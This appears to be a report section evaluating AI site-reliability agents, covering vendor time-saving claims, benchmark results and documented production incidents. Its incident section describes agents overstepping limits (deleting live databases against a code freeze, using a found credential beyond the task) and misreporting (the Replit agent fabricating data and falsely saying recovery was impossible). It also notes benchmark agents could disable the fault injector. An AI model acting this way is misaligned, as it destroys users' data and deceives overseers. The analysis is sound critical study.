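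In the same Microsoft guide, a read-only agent could quickly identify the root cause when it had web server logs, disk metrics and configuration changes. When any of these was missing, it struggled, as a human engineer would. The guide concludes that diagnosis depended less on the model than on the evidence. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar view from production comparisons, which attribute much of an agent's advantage to gathering more evidence and less to reasoning better over the same evidence. A company with poor telemetry should therefore expect less from these products than their makers report, and a better model may not help much.

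### What the time savings measure

The main productivity figures come from Bharadwaj and Tu, AWS's preview as reported by InfoQ (2026), and Microsoft's release announcement. Only some of these figures compare the agent with a baseline.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% shorter mean time to insight | Adobe's own deployment | Manual triage | How much sooner the service recovered |
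| Up to 75% lower mean time to repair (MTTR) | AWS's preview | No comparison group given | The typical result |
| 94% root-cause accuracy | AWS's preview | None given | How hard the incidents were and who judged the answers |
| Over 35,000 incidents mitigated and over 20,000 engineering hours saved a month | Microsoft's own services | None | How many incidents there were in total, and how Microsoft estimated the hours |
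| Daily performance alerts cut from 30–40 to under 10 | Ecolab, a Microsoft customer | Ecolab before the agent | Whether outages became rarer or shorter |

Adobe's figure is the most informative because it compares the agent with people who do the same job. Bharadwaj and Tu also report that diagnostic accuracy stayed comparable. But time to insight covers only the diagnosis, and customers are still waiting for the fix when it ends. Microsoft's documentation describes a manual repair with five minutes of investigation and ten minutes of fixing. If an agent cut the investigation by 90%, the whole repair would fall from 15 minutes to 10.5, a saving of 30%. The saving would be larger for incidents that take hours to diagnose and seconds to fix.

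Vendors argue for write access by pointing to the remaining ten minutes. In Microsoft's example, the engineer spends them finding the right page in the Azure portal, clicking through confirmations and waiting for the operation to finish. With an agent in Review mode, the engineer only has to approve the action. But at 3:47 a.m. someone still has to wake up, read the evidence and decide, and the service stays degraded until they do. Only Autonomous mode removes that delay, so it saves the most time but also gives people the least control.

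AWS's "up to 75%" describes the best result, and the typical one could be much lower. Averages such as MTTR can also improve while the worst outages last just as long. Suppose a team has ten incidents a month, nine that take 20 minutes each and one that takes five hours. The mean is 48 minutes. An agent that cuts the nine short incidents to five minutes each lowers the mean to 34.5 minutes, a 28% improvement. The five-hour outage, which probably did the most harm to customers, lasts as long as before. Measuring long and short incidents separately would show whether an agent helps with both.

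Microsoft's figure of 20,000 hours a month is large, but spread over more than 1,300 agents it comes to only about 15 hours each, or roughly two working days. Any such figure also depends on an estimate of how long engineers would have needed without the agent, which nobody can observe directly. Overestimating that time for each incident would greatly inflate the total over tens of thousands of incidents.

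The announcement gives 35,000 mitigated incidents but not the total number of incidents or the number in which an engineer approved or corrected the action, so readers cannot calculate what share the agents resolved without a person. It also leaves out how many incidents recurred, and a restart that clears an alert for three hours could count as a mitigation.

Ecolab's figure may reflect a different but real benefit, which is that engineers have fewer alerts to read. An agent that groups related alerts or finds a recurring cause can save engineers' attention even if the number of faults stays the same. Fewer alerts could also hide a problem if someone needed to see the missing ones.

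Vendors also expect savings to grow as their agents learn. Microsoft says its agent "gets smarter over time", and AWS's agent records a lesson when an engineer corrects a failed investigation, so that it can avoid the mistake when the alarm fires again. This is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues found no study that reported cheaper resolution when an incident recurred. They also warn that an agent can retrieve an old, incorrect diagnosis as support for a new one, which makes it more confident but no more accurate.

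None of the 22 systems in the audit has a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. In the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only Narya, the earlier system for virtual machines, has one, covering fifteen months. The case for time savings from language-model agents therefore rests on one company's comparison of triage times and on figures from vendors. This evidence makes faster diagnosis credible, but nobody has yet shown how much sooner services recover.

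### What the agents cost to run

Both vendors charge by use. AWS bills for each second the agent spends on tasks and gives credits to customers who pay for AWS support. Since April 2026, Microsoft has charged for active work by the number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes. Under either scheme, incidents that the agent misdiagnoses cost the most, because the customer pays for the extra repair attempts as well as the longer outage.

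Corey Quinn, a cloud cost consultant quoted by InfoQ, joked that "MTTR drops from hours to minutes; invoices go from minutes to hours". Speaking about AI agents in general, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said customers often tell him that unpredictable costs keep them from deploying an agent at all, ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports.

The agent's fee is only part of the cost. An agent needs good telemetry to diagnose problems well, and cloud providers charge to collect and store it. In its guide for web servers, Microsoft warns that request logs are usually the largest source of volume and advises teams to measure the volume on a few machines before extending collection to the rest. Engineers also have to connect the data sources, write response plans and, for at least the first few weeks, review the agent's proposals.

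Microsoft's average gives a rough monthly budget for each agent. If an engineer's hour costs a company $100, the 15 hours saved each month are worth $1,500 per agent. The company loses money if the agent's charges, the additional telemetry and the engineers' supervision time cost more than that, unless shorter outages make up the difference. They could easily do so for a large online shop, but probably would not for an internal tool that fails twice a year.

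Teams can also use an agent to reduce their cloud bill. A post on Microsoft's blog describes a prototype that uses Azure SRE Agent to find out why spending rose and which resources look unused. It separates estimated savings from real ones, and its developers state that their screenshots are not evidence of measured customer savings. They also warn against simply adding up the savings from each recommendation, because moving a workload to a smaller machine, for example, leaves less to gain from a discount on the larger one. The prototype is meant only to report, because a resource that looks unused may still have a purpose, such as a disk that costs money every month with no machine attached but holds the copy a team needs for recovery.

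## How well do agents repair systems in tests?

The best evidence on repair comes from tests built around known failures, because there is no controlled comparison from production. In some tests, the agent receives recorded logs, metrics and traces from a past failure and has to work out the cause. In others, researchers run an application on a live cluster under artificial traffic, inject a fault and let the agent make changes to the system.

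Tests on recorded data cost little to run and give every agent the same evidence. But an agent's actions cannot change the recording, so these tests cannot show whether a restart would have helped. In the payment incident, an agent could get full marks for identifying the new release as the cause without having to roll it back.

### Diagnosis from recorded data

OpenRCA, a test from 2025, contains 335 failures from three real software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The model gets a plain-language question and has to find the time of the failure, the component at fault or the cause, depending on the question. In the best early result, 38 of the 335 failures were solved (11.34%).

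Scores have risen since, though *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models solve well under half of the cases. Better prompts do not seem to be enough. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study that ran five models through the whole test and sorted their mistakes into twelve types. The most common types appeared in both weak and strong models, and rewriting the prompts did not get rid of them.

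Many diagnosis agents follow a path set by their designers, such as a standard procedure or a vote among several models. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) pools cases from eight collections and finds that simpler set-ups, in which the model chooses where to look, diagnose better than the hand-crafted agents. The paper sets its threshold for a usable agent at 38.9%, the score of the best method that doesn't use a language model.

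A diagnosis also needs to explain how the faulty service caused the symptom. For *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used failures that researchers had injected deliberately, and traced each known cause forward to its symptoms. They then gave 500 such cases to 11 models. On average, the models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases. In 61.5%, they also connected that service to the symptom by a path the failure had actually taken. So about one in five correct identifications lacked a correct explanation. In the payment incident, such an agent might blame the payment service but miss the retries from checkout, and then not check whether they had stopped after the rollback.

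The models found the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases. This figure matters most for repair, because a missing cause leaves part of the problem in place and an extra one leads to a change in a healthy service. Most older tests cannot measure any of this because they label only the root cause. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of 5,000 agent runs, had to add the paths to an existing test.

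ORCA-bench, also from 2026, tests whether coding agents are ready for on-call diagnosis and gives no repair rate. Its 1,079 tasks give agents source code as well as telemetry. Zhao and colleagues report that agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases. They list ORCA-bench as a live test, while Tian and colleagues group it with tests that present a fixed incident through simulated tools or a recorded window.

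### One failure at a time on a live cluster

ITBench and AIOpsLab, both from 2025, were early live tests. Zhao and colleagues describe the resolution rates on ITBench as low, and even these rates could overstate how well an agent repairs systems. A restart loop could pass many ITBench problems. Clark and colleagues also found that in both tests the program injecting the fault ran visibly on the cluster. An agent could find that program and switch it off, which an engineer can't do with a real bug.

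AIOpsLab splits each failure into separate tasks for detecting, locating, explaining and repairing it. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system solved 66.3% of the 86 tasks, against 41.9% for the best earlier system. This score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a task 67% of the time by this measure. Failed attempts can do harm in production, so the single-attempt figures are more useful. On 63 tasks with unfamiliar kinds of fault, a small model that Yang and colleagues trained for the job averaged 42.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 41.3%.

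SREGym, the set of 90 staged failures from Clark and colleagues, is more informative because it scores diagnosis and repair in the same run. Each agent tried every problem three times, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. The researchers then repeated the test with noise, meaning short disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a container that crashes and recovers. The figures with noise are in parentheses.

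| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% (62.6%) | 75.6% (76.3%) | 60.7% (53.7%) |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% (51.5%) | 78.5% (61.1%) | 54.8% (39.6%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% (59.3%) | 63.7% (61.9%) | 53.3% (45.9%) |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% (38.1%) | 40.4% (41.9%) | 27.4% (26.7%) |

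The two headline results, 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair, come from different agents. The best agent succeeded at both in the same run about 61% of the time, and about 54% with noise.

Stratus, which can undo a failed repair and try again, often repaired systems it had misdiagnosed. With Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, it repaired the system in 78.5% of runs, 54.8% with the right diagnosis and 23.7% with a wrong one. About three in ten of its successful repairs therefore came with a wrong diagnosis. Besides retrying, agents sometimes succeeded without the right diagnosis by applying a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom. Customers still get their service back, but a wrong diagnosis may lead engineers to take the wrong steps to prevent a recurrence.

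A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a repair either. Across the agents, repair succeeded in 68–89% of the runs that had one.

The language model Sonnet 4.6 graded each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about it. The same model powered two of the agents, which might have biased its grades in their favour. But a human expert reached the same verdict on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses, so any bias probably had little effect on the results.

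Agents did much better on familiar failures than on unfamiliar ones, a difference the averages don't show. On 34 problems taken from older tests, the agents with Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 got both parts right in 58–64% of runs without noise. On 13 problems of new types, such as hardware faults and the retry storm in the hotel application, this fell to 15–28%. In one of the new problems, the researchers made reads from a machine's disk fail intermittently. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run and never proposed checking the disk, which restarting or rewriting the application would not have repaired.

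Thirteen problems is a small sample, however. Claude Code got both parts right in 11 of 39 runs on the new types without noise and in 19 of 39 with it. Noise can hardly have helped, so chance must explain much of that gap. With noise, Claude Code did almost as well on the new types (48.7%) as on the old ones (52.0%), but Stratus and Codex did far worse on the new types in both conditions. The weakness on new types is clear for those two and less certain for Claude Code.

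### An hour of overlapping faults

In most SREGym problems, an agent handles one incident and can then stop, which an on-call engineer can't do. Tian and colleagues built SRE-Marathon to test agents under continuous operation. It introduces about sixty faults over an hour, followed by half an hour with no new ones. The rate of new faults rises fourfold over the hour. On average, about six faults are active at once, with ten or eleven at the peak. The test removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

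The agent gets a turn of up to 110 seconds every two minutes. It receives the full list of alerts so far and can keep notes between turns, but it isn't told when a fault begins. Some faults are ordinary bugs. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price and rejects anything under a dollar. The faulty code passes the service's own tests and reaches the cluster through the normal release process, as such bugs do in real companies.

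For each fault $f$, the test checks three steps. The agent correlates the fault if it reports an incident that contains at least one of the fault's alerts ($a_f = 1$). It locates the fault if it names exactly the right service and the right artifact, such as a setting or a piece of code ($b_f = 1$). It repairs the fault if the service recovers, and stays healthy, while the fault is still active ($c_f = 1$). With $N$ faults, the Marathon-Score is

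$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right) \times \frac{1}{N} \sum_f \frac{a_f + a_f b_f + a_f b_f c_f}{3}$$

where $d$ is 1 if the agent attempts even one forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a run has four faults. The agent correlates the first, locates it and rolls back the faulty release in time, which earns 1 point. It correlates and locates the second, but its restart helps for only a minute, so it earns 2/3. It correlates the third but gets no further, which earns 1/3. It repairs the fourth without reporting an incident for it, which earns nothing because a step counts only if the agent has completed the earlier ones. The total is 2 points out of 4, for a score of 50, which one attempt to read a secret would cut to 25.

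By the same formula, an agent that correlated and located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7. Tian and colleagues' own agent, ORBIT, made no changes but scored about 26, almost entirely from correlation.

The researchers compared ten methods, nine of them with each of two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows a selection. The last column shows how many requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, as a percentage of the number when nobody intervened.

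| Method and model | Score | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Degraded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| Runbook, no model | 33.5 | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.3 | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 84.5% |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 25.4 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 150.5% |
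| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4 | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3 | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 80.7% |

Runbook, the method in second place, is a script that uses a fixed table to match each kind of alert to one action. Errors and slow responses trigger a rollback, missing capacity triggers extra replicas, and nearly everything else triggers a restart. Runbook had the highest repair rate, at 2.4%, or about one fault in forty. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three steps, and it did so three times in six runs.

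Fixed rules also contribute a lot to Keep-agent's success. It groups alerts with the rule engine of Keep, an open-source alert platform, then makes one model call per turn to diagnose the incidents and plan repairs. RAG makes the same kind of model call with the same prompt but leaves the grouping to the model. It scored 23.5 with Kimi and 8.2 with Luna, while Keep-agent scored 41.3 and 31.3. Since the two methods differ only in how they group alerts, this is good evidence that rules group them better than these models do. Keep-agent with Kimi was also cheap, at $0.72 a run, while a run with Codex cost $4.45 and scored 8.1.

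As faults accumulated, most agents wrote more reports without making many more repairs. ReAct, which lets the model choose every step, went from about 4 reports per turn to more than 35, while its queries rose only from 9 to 14. When agents acted, they usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. With Kimi, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted faulty services that it never repaired.

A correct fix could still come too late, as Claude Code's rollback did in the image-tag case. Keep-agent responded quickly to the same kind of fault and its rollback succeeded, but the symptom took up to five minutes to clear, and the test removed the fault two minutes after that.

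### Actions that did not help

A figure above 100% in the last column means that users had more failed or slow requests with the agent than with no action. RAG with Kimi left users with 1,505 such requests for every 1,000 they would have had otherwise. Codex, Claude Code and two diagnosis methods called COCA and OpsMem were also above 100% with Kimi, and so was the scripted runbook, which uses no model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, RAG and the other four model-based methods were all below 100%.

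Some of the variation in these percentages is due to chance. ORBIT changed nothing, so its result should have been exactly 100%, but it was 92.8% with Kimi and 98.6% with Luna. OpsMem made only five changes in three runs with Kimi and ended at 124.3%. The test compares each agent with a single recording of a run without intervention, and small differences between runs can add up. Claude Code's 103.1% with Kimi is therefore no evidence of harm. RAG's 150.5%, after 68 actions, is much harder to attribute to chance.

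Tian and colleagues also measured how often agents changed things they had no reason to touch. Each fault has a scope, the set of services it could affect through the application's dependencies. The measure, which they call intervention risk, is

$$\text{risk} = \frac{n_{\text{out}} + n_{\text{forb}}}{n_{\text{exec}} + n_{\text{forb}}}$$

where $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of actions outside the scope of the incident that the agent cited, $n_{\text{forb}}$ the number of forbidden attempts and $n_{\text{exec}}$ the number of actions it carried out. No method attempted anything forbidden, so the results reflect only actions out of scope. ReAct had the highest share, 21.7% with Kimi and 34.9% with Luna. An agent that misses its target one time in three would be alarming on a system with customers.

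A low share of out-of-scope actions is not reassuring by itself. RAG with Kimi stayed in scope with 98.5% of its actions but still did the most harm, and 47% of its actions touched no service with an active fault. An agent can follow the rules by citing an incident and restarting a service within its scope, but if the fault has already gone, the restart only interrupts a working service.

### Why the two tests disagree

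The best repair rate is 78.5% in SREGym and 2.4% in SRE-Marathon. SRE-Marathon used cheaper models, but weaker models cannot account for most of this gap, because Kimi K2.5 was used in both tests and its results also differed widely. With Stratus, it repaired about 40% of the SREGym failures, while no method that used it in SRE-Marathon repaired more than 2.3% of the faults. This comparison is rough because the agents around the model differed.

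Load is a better explanation. Tian and colleagues also tested ReAct, again with Kimi, in shorter runs where the faults stayed until the end. It repaired 50% of the faults when there were five, 18.3% when there were ten, and 0.6% when there were about sixty. Its score for grouping alerts fell much less, from 80.0% to 69.4%. The short runs also differed in their schedules and in how often the agent got a turn, so load may not be the whole cause. Still, the 50% repair rate with five faults is close to what Kimi achieved in SREGym.

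Many repairs that count as successes in SREGym would have come too late in SRE-Marathon, even if the agent had found the fault at once and had nothing else to do. In SREGym without noise, Claude Code took an average of 702 seconds to repair a failure and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 took 771, counting runs that hit the time limit as the full 30 minutes. No fault in SRE-Marathon is scheduled to last longer than 720 seconds.

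SRE-Marathon also scores diagnoses more strictly than SREGym, where an agent can describe the cause in its own words and a model judges the description. In SRE-Marathon, the service and artifact the agent names must exactly match the official answer or a listed alternative, so a correct diagnosis in unexpected words scores zero. This rule affects the Marathon-Score but not the repair rate, which depends only on the agent's actions and the state of the system.

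Neither figure is a forecast for production. Tian and colleagues deliberately compressed their schedule and do not claim that a normal hour brings sixty faults. Real faults also do not vanish after twelve minutes, so customers still benefit from a rollback in the fifteenth minute, even though it is late. SREGym is easier than production because its agents know that there is a failure to investigate and have half an hour with little else going on. A quiet night with one broken release is probably more like SREGym, while SRE-Marathon is closer to a major outage, when failures spread, alerts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and a team would most like to have help.

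Stronger models would probably raise the SRE-Marathon scores. The researchers kept each run under $8 and state that neither model they tested was the most capable available. In SREGym, replacing Kimi with Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent nearly doubled the repair rate and cut the average repair time by more than 40%. An agent under continuous load needs both a high repair rate and fast repairs. The SREGym results are also ageing, since that test used a version of GPT-5.4 from March 2026.

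The SRE-Marathon ranking is also tentative, because each method ran only once per application, on one schedule of faults. ReAct scored 20.1 on the shop application, but 7.3 and 17.0 on two other schedules for the same application. Keep-agent's lead over the script is smaller than the spread in those scores, and it disappears when Luna replaces Kimi. The low repair rate was more consistent, since ReAct repaired at most 5.1% of the faults on any of the three schedules.

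## What has gone wrong when agents changed production systems?

The agents in these tests worked on demonstration applications, so their mistakes harmed no customers. Since 2025, several agents have damaged live systems. Most were coding agents, which developers use to write and change software, rather than operations agents. But a coding agent with production credentials can run the same commands as an operations agent and do the same damage.

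### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The failure became public in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a report of a 13-hour interruption caused by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people who used them, so Kiro had an operator's permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

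In its public reply, Amazon attributed the event to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual change. The event affected only Cost Explorer in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. In comments reported in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

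The two sides disagree about the cause, but they agree that Cost Explorer failed, that engineers were using an AI tool at the time, that access controls did not stop the change, and that AWS introduced peer review afterwards.

Amazon's claim of coincidence has some basis. According to Engadget, the company's leadership wanted 80% weekly use of Kiro, and a tool used that widely will be in use during some outages it did not cause. But the newspaper's sources say that Kiro chose the destructive step. A misconfigured role explains how a deletion could reach production, but not the decision to delete. An ordinary script with the same role would have deleted the environment only if a person had written that command into it. An engineer could have made the same choice. Replacing a broken environment is a common repair in cloud computing, and it might have been the right one in a test environment.

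The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, which sounds more like operations work than coding. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both denials could be true if the incident hit an internal system.

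No public document establishes what Kiro did. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and its reply does not address the reported deletion. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. AWS commits to a public summary only when an event has broad and significant customer impact, and as of July 2026 its list of summaries has no entry for December 2025. The interruption affected one service in one region, so it probably fell below that threshold.

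The most useful missing fact is whether Kiro requested approval before acting. If an engineer read a plan to delete the environment and approved it, human review failed, and the second reviewer that AWS now requires might have caught the mistake. If someone had turned off approval requests, the agent was running unattended with far too much access. The answer would also affect who should take responsibility for the outage.

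### Bad advice on Amazon's retail site

In March 2026 an AI tool contributed to a failure at Amazon without changing anything itself. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents on the company's retail website in a single week. In one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before managers met to discuss the document.

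Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The company does not say whether this incident was the six-hour outage.

The tool in this incident was a copilot (L1), and an engineer carried out the change. Keeping a person in charge of every action did not help, because the engineer believed the advice. An old wiki page can also mislead an engineer who reads it directly, but the page usually shows when it was last edited, which a tool's summary may leave out.

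### Replit, July 2025

Replit's coding agent builds and runs applications from users' descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent 12 days building an application with it. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent could still write to the live database. It deleted the data and then, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), fabricated data that concealed the loss.

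When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reports that he tried the rollback and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, NDTV reports. The company also began to separate development and production databases automatically, worked on its rollback system, and started to build a planning-only mode for the agent, according to Fortune (2025). Separating the databases keeps the agent away from live data without relying on a more strongly worded instruction.

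Lemkin also asked the agent why it had acted as it did. According to Tom's Hardware, one of the agent's answers was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Such answers are poor evidence of the cause, although press coverage often presents them as confessions. The model generated this one afterwards in response to a question, just as it generated the false answer about the rollback.

### PocketOS, April 2026

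PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task involved staging, a test copy of the system, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking anyone, it found a token elsewhere in the system, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. PocketOS had created this token, which works like a password for software, to manage internet domain names. The company's founder, Jer Crane, says he did not know it could also delete storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent used the token to delete the volume that held the production database, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

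Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old, according to the copy of Crane's post on Readwise. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Some rental businesses could not find records for customers who had come to pick up their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

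Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the data within days. The article reports finding no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway also changed its API, the interface other programs use to send it commands, so that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours.

Railway's customers already had this protection when they deleted a volume by hand on its website, as people usually do, but not when they or their agents deleted one through the API, as agents do. In *Postgress volume lost*, a forum thread about a database that a customer had lost eleven days before PocketOS lost its own, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window did not apply to the API.

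Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes an explanation that the agent produced later. According to this explanation, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. The explanation has the same weakness as the Replit agent's account of its panic, but a mix-up between staging and production is at least consistent with what happened.

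Antipov (2026) reports a similar case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"), writing that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test database and destroyed it in July 2026. The agent had unrestricted access, and backups restored only part of the data.

### Two reports about an operations agent

Railway also has a built-in agent that can diagnose and change the services its customers run. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, writes that he asked it to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database program, installed a new one, and replaced the disk with an empty one. The old disk held about 400 megabytes of backups from a production database.

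*AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026) describes a similar result for another customer in May 2026. The agent was helping the customer recover from an earlier incident when it attached an empty volume in place of one with 433 megabytes of data. The customer asked Railway whether the original still existed.

These reports come closest to the work of an operations agent, but the evidence for them is weak. Each comes from a single customer's post, and the first thread is marked "solved" but shows no public answer from Railway.

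If the posts are accurate, the repair would have passed a check for the original connection error even though the customer's data was gone, because an empty database still accepts connections. The first customer had also asked only for an analysis, which is work for a read-only investigator (L2), but the agent had write access and used it.

### How ordinary automation failed at AWS

The largest failure in this period involved conventional automation. AWS had a fourteen-and-a-half-hour outage in Northern Virginia on October 19 and 20, 2025. It started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* details the sequence.

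Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that translates a name into the network addresses of machines. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the right addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so the system keeps working if one fails.

That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. Before it started, it confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use. While it worked, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one. Meanwhile, the second Enactor was running a routine clean-up of outdated plans, and it deleted the old plan that had just come back into use, which left DynamoDB's regional address pointing to nothing.

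The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the DNS records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but by then other systems had failed. The software that manages the servers behind AWS's virtual machines had to renew its claim on a very large number of servers at once. The claims expired faster than it could renew them, and every retry lengthened the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they cleared the queues by limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

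Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing working load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, because the check results kept switching between healthy and unhealthy. Engineers turned off the automatic failover to get that capacity back. AWS also disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

### Which failures are specific to agents

The table compares this outage with the three best-documented deletions by agents.

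| Weakness | Cost Explorer | Replit | PocketOS | AWS, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access went beyond what the task needed | Yes, according to Amazon | Yes, to live data during a freeze | Yes, through a token for domain names | No, changing DNS was the program's job |
| No effective check came just before the deletion | No second approval, according to the Financial Times | Yes | Yes | Yes, the check was out of date |
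| The software chose a deletion that nobody had requested or programmed | Reportedly; Amazon does not address this | Yes | Yes | No, the clean-up was part of the design |
| The software acted against a written instruction | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| The software gave false information about the damage | None reported | Yes | None reported | None reported |

Excessive access and missing checks are old problems. A tired engineer or a faulty script could also have deleted the database with the PocketOS token. Storing backups inside the volume they are meant to protect would have been dangerous even without AI.

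Agents differ most clearly from conventional automation in how they respond to an obstacle. The slow Enactor retried the same update when another Enactor blocked it, because its design gave it no alternative. When the PocketOS agent lacked a working credential, it searched for another and found one that its owner had never meant the agent to use. This ability makes agents useful in unfamiliar incidents, but it also means a team cannot predict an agent's actions from its task. The team has to consider everything the agent could do with its own credentials and any others it can find.

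AI agents can also break their written instructions, whereas a conventional program applies a rule against deleting data every time once a programmer has built it in. The agents at Replit and PocketOS both did things that their plain-language instructions prohibited. According to The Indian Express, Crane concluded that such prompts are advisory and that real limits belong in the infrastructure.

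The remedies also differ. AWS traced its outage to a specific flaw in the order of events, and it can fix that flaw and test the fix. Railway could delay deletions, which protects its customers against that one action. But correcting a line of code won't remove the agent's tendency to guess, and its next wrong guess may lead to a different command.

None of this means conventional automation is safer overall. The October outage did far more damage than all the agent cases above, because so many services depended on one address. The agents controlled much smaller systems, so the limited damage they did is weak evidence of what an agent could do with control over a system as central as AWS's DNS.

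### What the record leaves out

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, so it has a commercial reason to look for cases. Even if accurate, the count does not give a failure rate, because there is no public count of the changes agents have made to production systems. The rate would be about 1.9% if agents had made 10,000 changes, but about 0.02% if they had made a million.

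Comparing agents with people is difficult for the same reason. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking this would require the number of changes engineers made with and without AI tools, and the number that went wrong in each group.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. The public heard about Replit and PocketOS because their users posted angry accounts, and about Cost Explorer because employees spoke to a newspaper. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another loss that, like a deleted database, attracts attention. A restart that drops a few hundred payments at a busy hour probably wouldn't. Because restarts and scaling changes are much more common than deletions in operations work, the known cases provide the least evidence about operations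 agents' usual actions.

Incident databases do not fill this gap, because they mostly collect press coverage. The AI Incident Database's reports on the Cost Explorer outage include *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a blog post that retells the news without new evidence. It presents as fact that Kiro acted without human approval, which Amazon has not confirmed. The OECD's AI-written entry on Replit refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. Business Today writes that the PocketOS agent bypassed a delay on deletions, but Railway's API had no such delay at the time. Anyone who counts or classifies cases from these sources will reproduce their errors.

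None of the cases above involves the operations agents that Microsoft and AWS sell. This is only weak evidence that those products are safe, since a customer whose agent restarts the wrong service doesn't have to tell anyone.

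## Why does control become the main concern once agents can act?

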